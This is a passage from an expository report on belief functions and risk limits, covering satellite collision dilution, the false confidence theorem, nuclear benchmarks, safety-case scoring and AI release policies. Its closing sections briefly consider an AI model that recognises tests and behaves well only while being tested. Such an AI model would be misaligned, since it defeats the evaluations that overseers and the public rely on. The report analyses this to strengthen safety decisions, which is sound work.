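*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other, and uses the width of the predicted class's interval as the uncertainty score. It tests the design on nine datasets, including two from autonomous driving. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats a larger credal set as a sign that a language model has limited or conflicting evidence.

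These widths are not bounds in the sense of the release example, because nobody assessed a witness or a test to arrive at them. During training, the correct belief is 1 for every set that contains the true class and 0 for every other set, which puts all the mass on one class and none on ignorance. Any width at test time comes from the network's failure to reproduce that pattern. The experiments suggest that the width may be a good warning sign, but a developer who wanted to act on it would need a threshold above which the system defers to a person, and BetP doesn't supply one.

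### Simplifying the masses without changing the decision

Keeping the whole belief function takes extra computation, because the number of sets with mass can grow quickly as evidence accumulates. In *Decision-Aware Approximation of Belief Functions for Evidential Combinatorial Optimization*, Afifi (2026) studies how to merge sets without changing which option is chosen. The problem is to find the cheapest route when the evidence gives only ranges for the costs. The usual method merges the sets that are most similar.

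In Afifi's example, the lower expected cost is 1.8 for a direct route and 3.2 for a route with two legs. The evidence consists of three sets of possible costs. In two of them, with masses of 0.3 each, the legs cost between 0 and 1, but the lowest cost of the direct route is 0 in one and 6 in the other. Merging these two similar sets and keeping the higher bounds raises the lower expected cost of the direct route to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so the choice switches to the two-leg route, which is worse under the original evidence. Either of the other two merges would have left the choice unchanged.

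Afifi's method first solves the full problem and then picks the merges that least distort the cost of the best route. Across 2,500 random problems with three to six sets, reduced to two, it changed the decision in 2.5% of cases. Methods that keep the masses as similar as possible to the originals, or keep the largest ones, changed it in 13.6% to 16.9%. The merged sets still give upper as well as lower expected costs, and when routes were chosen by upper expected cost, Afifi's method changed the decision in 2.4% of cases. A pignistic probability gives each route only one expected cost, so it could not support both kinds of decision.

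These were small problems, and a method that needs the full solution first saves no work on a single decision. Afifi also tested a version that merges sets as the evidence comes in, before the best route is known. Reducing about 40 sets to two changed the decision in 11.1% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the best similarity method. When the decision depended on the plausibility of going over a budget instead of on expected cost, the two methods did about equally well, changing the decision in 19.6% and 21.1% of cases.

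## Uncertain risks and fixed limits in spaceflight, nuclear power and safety arguments

Satellite operators compare an uncertain risk with a fixed limit many times a year. When tracking data predict that a satellite will pass close to another object, the operator computes a single probability of collision. NASA's usual rule is to consider moving the satellite if that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. Statisticians have argued since 2017 that the computed probability can be low because the tracking data are poor, even when the satellite is in danger.

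### How worse tracking lowers the collision probability

The calculation uses three distances. D is the estimated distance between the two objects at their closest approach. S is the standard deviation of the error in their estimated relative position, in each direction. R is the combined radius of the objects, which collide if the true distance is less than R. The standard method spreads the true position in a bell curve around the estimate and adds up the probability inside a circle of radius R. When S is much larger than R, the result is approximately

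P(collision) ≈ [R² ÷ (2S²)] × exp(−D² ÷ (2S²))

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine a case where D is five times R. If the combined radius is 10 metres and the estimated miss is 50 metres, their four levels of uncertainty give:

| Uncertainty, S | Computed probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.0021 | yes |
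| 35 m | 0.0147 | yes |
| 200 m | 0.0012 | yes |
| 1,600 m | 0.00002 | no |

The probability rises at first because a wider curve reaches the collision zone. It then falls because the curve spreads so widely that little of it lies inside the zone. Engineers call this fall *probability dilution*. An operator who replaced good tracking data with very poor data could therefore bring the probability below the limit without making the satellite safer.

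Dilution also caps the computed collision probability. If S is ten times R, the computed probability of a miss is at least 99.5%, even when the estimated miss distance is zero. Balch and colleagues calculated how often a limit of 0.00044, which NASA had used to mark high-risk events, would flag a real head-on collision. With a combined radius of 10 metres, it flags 91.2% of them when the uncertainty is 100 metres and 64.8% when it is 200 metres. Above about 337 metres it flags none.

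Lowering the limit helps, but the limit still isn't the chance of missing a real collision. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects on course for a direct hit, with a combined radius of 10 metres and an uncertainty of 100 metres. In 2% of the predictions, the computed probability was below a limit of 1 in 10,000, so the operator would have dismissed the event 200 times as often as the limit suggests.

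### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that any probability the operator doesn't give to "collision" must go to "no collision". Weak evidence for a collision therefore turns into strong confidence in a miss. A belief function can instead leave that weight uncommitted to either outcome.

Their *false confidence theorem* generalises this to any method that uses data to produce a probability distribution over an unknown continuous quantity, such as a position. For any confidence level below 100%, say 99%, and any frequency below 100%, say 95%, there is a false claim about the quantity to which the method will give at least 99% probability in at least 95% of repeated datasets.

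The proof takes a very small region around the true value. Because the distribution has no infinitely high peaks, a small enough region almost always gets less than 1% of the probability. The false claim that the true value lies outside the region then gets more than 99%.

Belief functions don't escape the problem automatically. Martin, in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), notes that some non-additive beliefs, in which the belief in a claim and in its opposite can add up to less than 1, still suffer from false confidence. A belief function with only a tiny ignorance mass would behave almost like a probability. Balch and colleagues therefore adopt a criterion from Martin and Chuanhai Liu. For every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1,

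probability that the data give Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α is at most α

A false claim can thus reach a belief of 0.99 in no more than 1% of datasets. An ordinary confidence region meets this standard when treated as a belief function with a mass of 1 − α on the region and α on the whole frame. Satellite operators can apply this by drawing an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and moving the satellite if the ellipsoids overlap. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, this rule misses at most 0.227% of impending collisions if the errors are unbiased and follow the assumed normal distribution.

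Applying the pignistic transformation to such a belief function can reintroduce dilution. For example, a circle of three standard deviations around the estimated position has a confidence of 98.9%, and the transformation shares that mass equally over all the positions inside it. For the 50-metre miss, the probability of collision then falls from about 0.00027 when the uncertainty is 200 metres to 0.000004 when it is 1,600 metres, while the plausibility of collision is 1 in both cases.

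Smets would merge outcomes according to what is at stake. If all misses have the same consequences, only "collision" and "no collision" remain, and the probability of collision is 0.5 at both levels of uncertainty. But even when the circle lies well clear of the collision zone, the remaining 1.1% of mass gives a collision a probability of 0.0055. An operator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would then have to move the satellite at every close approach.

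### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that affected claims exist, but they may be claims nobody bases decisions on, such as those about a tiny region around an unknown true value. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, partly identifies the claims at risk. Roughly, they are the complements of convex sets, which are sets without dents or holes. "No collision" is an example, since it covers every position outside a disc. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) finds the effect in a problem related to Fieller's theorem, which concerns the ratio of two unknown averages.

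Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, argue that the fault lies in how analysts derive the probability of a distance from probabilities of positions. They work with the distance directly and calculate how often a true distance equal to the two objects' combined radius would produce an estimate larger than the observed one. In their example, the combined radius is 2, the true distance 1.99, the uncertainty 2.5 and the estimated distance 5. The usual method gives a collision a probability of about 0.05, while theirs gives it a confidence of 0.222. In simulations of this barely colliding pair, their method assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of datasets, however noisy the data.

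This answers the satellite problem with a single distribution, so single numbers don't always mislead. But Cunen and colleagues claim only that their distribution avoids overconfidence in statements about intervals, and it would still be overconfident about the odd-shaped claims in the theorem's proof. It also has to be built for a particular question, whereas an analysis that starts with masses can serve several.

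A Bayesian can instead blame the starting assumption. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, shows that the standard formula follows from Bayes' rule if every position on an infinite plane is equally likely beforehand. Almost all of that plane lies outside the collision zone, so this assumption makes a miss practically certain from the start. A better starting distribution would have to come from past conjunctions. Morris and colleagues tried to fit one to data from the Hubble Space Telescope, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their calculation.

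If the starting distribution matched reality, a diluted probability would be accurate in the sense that, of a million close approaches with a collision probability of 0.00002, about 20 would end in collision. Balch and colleagues instead measure the share of real collisions that the avoidance rule fails to catch, which could be 100% in the same group. An operator can therefore face a low risk at each close approach while the rule does nothing to reduce it.

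### What operators reply

NASA's analysts accept that dilution happens. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are unlikely to be next to each other, but you haven't learned that they are far apart. When the probability is low but based on poor data, their decision table gives "No Conclusion", and the default is to leave the satellite alone.

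They defend this default on two grounds. Manoeuvres have drawbacks and dangers, including stuck thrusters and lost scientific data. Operators also already accept the risk from debris that nobody can track. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, estimate that about 92% of the objects in low orbit that could disable a satellite are too small to track. The second argument is weaker, because having to accept some risks does not justify accepting others that could be avoided.

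The workload argument is stronger. Hejduk and Snow counted the events per satellite per year that each rule would have flagged half a day before closest approach:

| Altitude | Probability above 1 in 10,000 | Extra events where dilution could hide a serious risk | Three-standard-deviation ellipse touches the collision zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 0.95 | 1.13 | 75.4 |
| 350–500 km | 8.06 | 3.88 | 248.0 |

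The ellipse rule would increase the number of manoeuvres for the higher satellites from about one a year to 75. Operators would not accept that many, and frequent manoeuvres could prevent the satellites from doing their work.

The middle column uses a compromise that Salvatore Alfano proposed. The analyst shrinks the uncertainty on paper until the computed probability peaks, and then compares the peak with the limit. For the 50-metre miss, the peak is 0.0147 even if the actual uncertainty is 1,600 metres, so the event counts as serious. The peak is a kind of worst case, the highest probability that the operator might have computed with better data. Satcat, a commercial conjunction service, offers this calculation. Hejduk and colleagues found that using it would roughly double the number of manoeuvres, and in 2019 they recommended against it because new radars were about to reveal many more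 objects.

Another alternative assumes that a collision is coming and computes how often an estimated miss as large as the observed one would then occur. This is a p-value, and the operator dismisses the event only if it is very small. The advantage is that the limit is an actual error rate. According to Morris and colleagues, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would catch 99.99% of collisions but require about eight times as many manoeuvres. NASA's present rule would catch an estimated 71% for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and only 39% for the Fermi telescope. These figures assume a direct hit and exclude untracked debris. They also suggest that the same limit does not protect every satellite equally.

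A looser p-value limit of 0.1 would catch about 90%, still more than the present rule does for any of the three. But even this limit could create much more work, as *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows. Among 76,225 NASA conjunction records, 315 had a collision probability of at least 1 in 10,000, while 5,246 had a p-value of at least 0.1. No collisions occurred in the data, so the records can show how many more warnings a cautious rule would produce but not how many lives or satellites it would save. NASA has kept collision probability for now. Its *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) treats it as the measure for compliance and discusses the errors that can affect it.

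### When doubting the evidence lowers the risk

The pignistic transformation can produce a similar effect outside spaceflight. Suppose a report puts a mass of 0.3 on "catastrophe" and 0.7 on "safe", and the analyst then learns that the report is worthless half the time. The standard response is to *discount* the report by halving each mass and moving the rest to the whole frame, which leaves 0.15 on "catastrophe", 0.35 on "safe" and 0.5 undecided.

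With twelve outcomes, one of them catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is 0.15 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.19. With two outcomes it is 0.15 + 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.40. The same doubt about the same report lowers the risk from 0.30 in one case and raises it in the other. In general, if the analyst moves a fraction d of the mass to the whole frame,

new BetP = (1 − d) × old BetP + d × (catastrophic outcomes ÷ all outcomes)

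Doubting a report therefore moves the pignistic probability of catastrophe towards the share of listed outcomes that are catastrophic. When that share is tiny, doubting a warning can make a decision look safe. Suppose a report assigns 0.02 to catastrophe, the limit is 0.01, and one of 500 outcomes is catastrophic. A developer who trusts the report should not release the model. If the developer decides the report is informative only 40% of the time, the probability falls to 0.008 + 0.6 ÷ 500 = 0.0092, and release becomes the better choice, even though the plausibility of catastrophe has risen from 0.02 to 0.608.

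The parallel with satellites is limited. In orbit, the collision zone is a small part of the space of positions, so great uncertainty always pushes the standard probability of collision towards zero. A list of outcomes has no equivalent of this small zone, and BetP can move either way. The false confidence theorem also doesn't apply to a list of two outcomes, because it needs a quantity that varies continuously. Its test needs a model of how the data would vary if someone collected them again, which tracking engineers have but a developer with a handful of dissimilar safety tests usually doesn't.

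### Limits on a frequency, and the confidence index

Nuclear regulators often set a limit on how often accidents may happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation and compares it with the mean of a plant's estimated frequency. Calculating a single mean requires a single probability distribution, so an analyst with a belief function must either reduce it to one distribution or compare a lower and an upper mean with the benchmark.

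A hypothetical plant shows how much the reduction matters. The evidence assigns a mass of 0.9 to a frequency between 0.01 and 0.1 accidents per 10,000 years, and a mass of 0.1 to a wider range, from 0.01 to 30, to cover a failure that engineers understand poorly.

| Method | Mean accidents per 10,000 years | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in each range | 0.01 | yes |
| Equal sharing over orders of magnitude | 0.41 | yes |
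| Equal sharing over frequencies | 1.55 | no |
| Highest value in each range | 3.09 | no |

Both middle rows divide the mass equally. Dividing it over frequencies gives the stretch from 20 to 30 a third of the wide range's mass, while dividing it over orders of magnitude gives it only about 5%. Engineers use both scales, and the evidence doesn't favour either. Splitting outcomes unevenly had the same effect on the release decision, but here the choice of scale alone changes the result, without anyone listing outcomes.

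Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, propose a different reduction. They keep known variability separate from lack of knowledge by combining random simulation with interval calculations. Because the resulting pairs of bounds can be hard for a decision-maker to interpret, they then compute a single *confidence index*, which is a weighted average of the two bounds. For a claim such as "the plant is within the limit",

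index = w × Bel + (1 − w) × Pl

where w expresses the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. This has the same form as the Hurwicz rule, applied to a probability instead of a utility.

In the example, the claim has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1, so the index is 1 − 0.1w. If the regulator requires 95% confidence, the plant passes when w is 0.5 or less. Changing from frequencies to orders of magnitude does not change the index, because a range that lies below the limit on one scale also lies below it on the other. However, the index ignores how far the plant might exceed the limit, so it would be the same if the wide range stopped at 1.1 accidents instead of 30.

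Dubois and Guyonnet apply the weighting only at the end of the analysis, when no further evidence can reduce the ambiguity. They contrast this with Bayesian analysis, which expresses ignorance as single probabilities at the start. Smets delayed converting belief functions to probabilities for a similar reason, but his method has no weight to set.

For satellites, Sanchez and Vasile (2024), in *Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, also compare belief functions with a limit. They assume that successive warnings about a conjunction come from a family of unknown distributions, and compute the belief and plausibility that the collision probability reaches a given level. They then classify the event by how much confidence the warnings justify. This can distinguish "probably safe" from "too little data to tell", which a diluted probability cannot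 do. Elkantassi and colleagues report that simulations of a related system gave detailed risk assessments, but its routine use was still under evaluation.

### Scoring the confidence in a safety argument

Many industries judge safety by an argument rather than a single calculated risk. A *safety case* breaks a claim such as "this train is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and links each to evidence. AI developers have adopted the method too. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows the claims and their support but not how strong the support is.

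In *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019), Wang, Guiochet and colleagues use belief functions to calculate confidence in a safety case's main claim from confidence in its evidence. The same group's *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018) applies the idea to European railway standards, using numbers from a survey of safety experts. In the later *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud and colleagues write the links between premises and conclusion as logical rules, such as "if the brakes and the software both work, the train can stop in time". They give each rule its own uncertainty and derive a formula for confidence in the conclusion.

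In the simplest case, Dempster's rule multiplies the masses. If the two premises and the rule linking them each have a belief of 0.9, and nothing counts against them, then the conclusion has a belief of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the remaining 0.271 is ignorance.

The result depends heavily on how the premises work together. Suppose the link is certain and the two premises have a belief of 0.9 each. If the conclusion needs both, its belief is 0.81. If either is enough, its belief is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. A reviewer who demanded 0.95 would reject the first argument and accept the second. Someone has to judge which case applies, and this can be hard when the premises overlap. *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* describes rules for complementary and redundant premises developed by the group at the French laboratory LAAS, where Guiochet works.

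A reviewer still has to turn the score into a decision to accept or reject the argument. For the train, belief in the conclusion is 0.729 and belief against it is 0. The proportional belief rule divides the first by the sum of the two, which gives 1 because the calculation leaves out the undecided 0.271. BetP adds half of the undecided part, giving 0.729 + 0.271 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.86, and a reviewer who counts only positive support would use 0.729. With a pass mark of 0.8, the argument passes under the first two methods and fails under the third.

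BetP also gives fairly high values to long, weak arguments. If a conclusion needs twenty independent premises with a belief of 0.9 each, its belief is only 0.12, but its BetP is 0.56, which makes it look slightly more likely to be true than false. Adding premises moves BetP towards 0.5 but never below it, unless there is evidence against one of them. That is a bad default for a safety claim, which the developer should have to support. Requiring a minimum belief avoids this problem, but may penalise a careful engineer for stating more assumptions than a careless one.

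Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested whether scores of this kind deserve trust. Rushby (2017) counts twelve proposals in their review, some based on evidence theory and others on Bayesian networks. Graydon and Holloway found that supporters usually relied on an example with a plausible answer, without controlled experiments or historical studies. When they varied the examples, the techniques could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before being used to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

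This criticism isn't specific to belief functions, and it predates the refinements by Idmessaoud and colleagues. But improving the formula doesn't replace the missing comparison between the scores and how systems later performed. Serious failures are rare in well-regulated industries, so that comparison would need many systems and a long time.

The inputs are another weakness, because experts usually express their judgements in words, such as "high confidence", and someone then assigns numbers to the words. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* calls these numbers "often a naive encoding" and proposes a version of the theory that uses ordered grades instead. Under one natural rule for grades, an argument is as strong as its weakest necessary premise, so twenty premises with "high" support give a conclusion with "high" support. This avoids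 the drop from 0.9 to 0.12, but it ignores that an argument is more likely to be wrong when it depends on twenty uncertain premises than on one. A graded result also can't be compared with a numerical risk limit, so the reviewer has to decide which grade is good enough.

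## Go or no-go decisions on releasing AI models

AI developers also compare evidence with a standard before they release a model, but they write the standard in words. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish policies that describe dangerous capabilities and the protections each one calls for. A release decision depends on whether the model has such a capability and, if so, whether the protections are good enough.

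### Thresholds and safeguards

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describe what a model can do. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. Some thresholds contain numbers, such as the one for automated research, which a model reaches if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. That number measures capability, not the probability of a catastrophe.

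Anthropic thinks that above each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" for safety, for instance that using or stealing the model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry and does not promise to do it alone. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its own models that explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy.

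The written policy used to be stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new version lets Anthropic argue from *marginal risk*, comparing the risk from its models with the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

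An argument from marginal risk changes the risk limit and leaves the masses alone. In the release example, holding the model back was worth 0. Suppose instead that half of the catastrophes would happen anyway, because another company would release a similar model. If p is the probability of catastrophe, holding is then worth −49.5p, and release is better when

1 − 100p > −49.5p, or p < 0.0198

The limit has almost doubled, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

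OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level it requires such safeguards during development as well. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already begun to monitor the model's reasoning wherever it acts as an agent, including in training, and planned tests with government agencies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead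 and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the aim as letting safety measures keep up with development. Anthropic had also limited how its own staff could use one frontier model while testing continued.

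The stated reason for the pause was doubt about a safeguard. In terms of belief functions, the evidence gave too little support to "safe", which can happen even when very little evidence supports "catastrophe". A single probability would make it hard to tell weak support for "safe" from strong support for "catastrophe".

### The European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a formal risk decision. Developers can follow it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, though this is not conclusive proof. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The estimate may be in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in numbers.

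One example in the code is a table that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. A developer with the masses from the release example could therefore report a probability of catastrophe between 0.1% and 10.1% instead of a single figure.

The code sets no common limit, so each company defines its own risk tiers and explains why they keep the risk acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The company must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that its tests missed some of the model's capabilities or that users will find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary,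 add protections, and assess the risk again.

One way to build in that margin would be to require the plausibility of catastrophe to be below the limit, because all of the ignorance mass would then count against release. BetP counts half of it when the frame has two outcomes, and less when the frame has more safe outcomes. The code also recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data do not permit a complete assessment, which seems to favour the stricter reading. But the only resulting instruction is that developers should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks.

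### How confident a safety case should make anyone

Safety cases are supposed to link the evidence to the decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that other industries use them for "go/no go" decisions, such as whether to build or license a system. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI now thinks developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. But it acknowledges that it is hard to make these documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

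Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, study how to measure confidence in the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They compare this to rating a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose past predictions of sunshine were right 19 times out of 20. That 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is and is not part of the forecast itself.

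Barrett and colleagues name Dempster–Shafer theory as one way to calculate such a figure, but choose Assurance 2.0. In this method, the developer first builds a logically sound argument, then searches for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of it, and then judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a small part of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident that all seven held, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. By the same arithmetic, reaching 99%, which matches a risk limit of 0.01, would take about 99.86% in each. They doubt that anyone could easily justify such figures for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more components. The requirement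 might be easier to meet if several different arguments supported the same claim.

The pignistic transformation would make the developer appear closer to the 95% target. Suppose that each of the seven components has a belief of 0.985 and that the rest is ignorance. The belief in the whole claim is then 0.90, but its BetP is 0.95 because the equal split counts half of the ignorance as support. The developer could therefore meet the target with about twice as much doubt about each component as a belief of 0.95 in the whole claim would allow.

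Practitioners are sceptical of all these numbers. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of quantitative confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby, who set out Assurance 2.0, think its final probabilities mean little in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing arguments. To make the inputs reproducible, Barrett and colleagues propose having several language models estimate them, as a panel of experts would. Similar models may well make similar mistakes, though, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

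The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the practice. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and testing is only one step. Much of the work on frontier AI instead treats a model as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. In evidence theory, finding nothing wrong supports "safe" only to the extent that the search would have found a danger, and the rest of the mass belongs on the whole frame.

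*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that no safety case can rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable but severe failures. Relying on a belief function whose frame leaves out an outcome may create the same false sense of safety.

No published decision to release or withhold a frontier model is known to have used belief functions. Outside frontier AI, researchers have used them both to score and to improve safety cases. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) uses them to find the parts of an argument where a change in confidence matters most. It assumes that no piece of evidence can be false, so each element has a mass for confidence, a mass for uncertainty and no mass against it. That assumption would not work for the release example, where an incident report counts against the model.

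### A further test

No developer has published masses, so this section uses the release example instead of a real case. The masses were 0.001 on "catastrophe", 0.899 on "safe" and 0.100 on both together. These gave catastrophe a probability of 0.051, and the decision was to hold the release. Suppose the developer now runs another test, which the model passes and which supports "safe" with mass 0.9.

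Dempster's rule moves nine tenths of the undecided mass to "safe" and leaves 0.010 on the whole frame. Nine tenths of the mass on "catastrophe" becomes conflict, which leaves 0.0001 on that outcome. After rescaling, catastrophe has a belief of 0.0001, a plausibility of 0.0101 and a pignistic probability of 0.0001 + 0.0100 ÷ 2 = 0.0051.

| Rule | Probability of catastrophe it uses | Expected utility of release | Choice |
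|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.0001 | +0.99 | release |
| Pignistic | 0.0051 | +0.49 | release |
| Cautious | 0.0101 | −0.01 | hold |

The pignistic and cautious rules now disagree, but only because the plausibility is 0.0001 above the risk limit. Nobody can assess the mass behind a safety test precisely enough for that gap to matter. If the developer had never rescaled the masses for conflict, either now or when adding the incident report, the plausibility would be exactly 0.01, which is the limit. Under the Hurwicz rule, release is the better choice for any pessimism index below 0.99, so the case for release is strong if the masses are right.

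### When the tests share a blind spot

The masses are right only if the three tests fail independently. Dempster's rule applies only to distinct bodies of evidence, a condition that *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) includes in its statement of the rule. A model that can recognise testing could break the independence assumption by behaving well in every test and badly afterwards. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and that developers of very capable systems should consider whether this makes much of their key evidence suspect.

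Suppose the first two tests share such a blind spot completely. The weaker one then adds nothing, so the developer should count only the stronger. This raises the pignistic probability of catastrophe before the further test from 0.051 to 0.102. If the further test is independent of the others, it lowers the probability to 0.0102, which is just above the limit, so the developer should hold. If it has the same blind spot, only the further test counts, because its mass of 0.9 makes it the strongest of the three. The probability is then 0.051, the same figure the developer got before the further test by treating the first two as independent.

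| Assumption about the three tests | Bel to Pl of catastrophe | BetP | Choice under BetP | Share of ignorance mass at which holding becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0001 to 0.0101 | 0.0051 | release | 99% |
| First two share a blind spot | 0.0002 to 0.0202 | 0.0102 | hold | 49% |
| All three share a blind spot | 0.001 to 0.101 | 0.051 | hold | 9% |

Complete overlap is an extreme case. Suppose instead that there is a chance q that the model recognises all three tests, that the tests otherwise fail independently, and that each test is as reliable overall as before. The chance that all three are uninformative is

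q + (0.2 − q) × (0.5 − q) × (0.1 − q) ÷ (1 − q)²

This replaces the 0.01 that the developer got by multiplying 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The incident report still counts as before.

| Chance that the model recognises all the tests | BetP after the three tests | BetP after unlimited tests with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0051 | close to 0 |
| 1% | 0.0095 | 0.0051 |
| 2% | 0.0139 | 0.0102 |
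| 5% | 0.0274 | 0.0255 |
| 10% | 0.0510 | 0.0510 |

A chance of about 1.1% that the tests share a weakness is enough to change the decision from releasing the model to holding it back. If the chance is 2% or more, further tests of the same kind can never justify release, because none of them addresses the shared weakness. A developer would probably struggle to show that the chance is as low as 1%.

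If the developer treats the tests as independent when all three share a blind spot, the plausibility comes out at 0.0101 instead of 0.101. Choosing a more cautious rule does not correct this mistake, because belief, plausibility and BetP are all calculated from the same wrong masses.

Assurance 2.0 has a formula that bears on the same problem. If E₁ is the first piece of evidence, a second piece E₂ multiplies the probability of a claim C by

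P(E₂, given C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂, given E₁)

The factor is large when E₂ would be unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim were true. If a model that fooled the first test would also fool the second, a second pass is likely whether or not the claim is true, so the factor is close to 1. The developer therefore gains most from evidence that could be wrong for different reasons than the first test, such as a study of the model's internal workings.

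### The case that one probability defeats the purpose

People use belief functions to represent ignorance explicitly, but the pignistic transformation hides that ignorance when they make a decision. The list of outcomes could then determine whether the developer releases the model. This is hardly a danger after three independent tests, because the list would need a hundred kinds of catastrophe for a single safe outcome before a decision based on BetP would be to hold the model back.

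The worry is serious if the first two tests share a blind spot. Holding the model back is the better choice when "catastrophe" gets more than 49% of the ignorance mass, and whether it does depends on how someone divided the outcomes. A list with one catastrophe and one safe outcome gives it 50%, so the developer holds the model back. Splitting "safe" into two outcomes lowers the probability of catastrophe from 0.0102 to 0.0069, so the developer releases it.

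Another problem arises if the person who decides sees only the final number. Suppose an auditor finds the blind spot after the developer has reported 0.0051. Nobody can correct that figure without the masses behind it. Even the combined masses are not enough, because they don't show how much of the support for "safe" came from each test. To remove the weaker test, the developer needs a separate record of its mass of 0.5. Smets' credal level therefore has to hold each piece of evidence as well as the combined result.

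An executive who sees only the number also cannot tell what the decision rests on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes questions to check whether decision-makers understand a safety case. One asks which claims they could remove without changing the decision. With the separate masses, the developer can answer it:

| Evidence removed | BetP of catastrophe | Choice |
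|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0051 | release |
| Incident report | 0.0050 | release |
| Weaker test | 0.0102 | hold |
| Strong test | 0.0255 | hold |
| Further test | 0.0510 | hold |

The release decision depends on all three tests. The incident report, which an executive might worry about most, makes almost no difference. The figure 0.0051 does not show how much each piece of evidence affects the decision.

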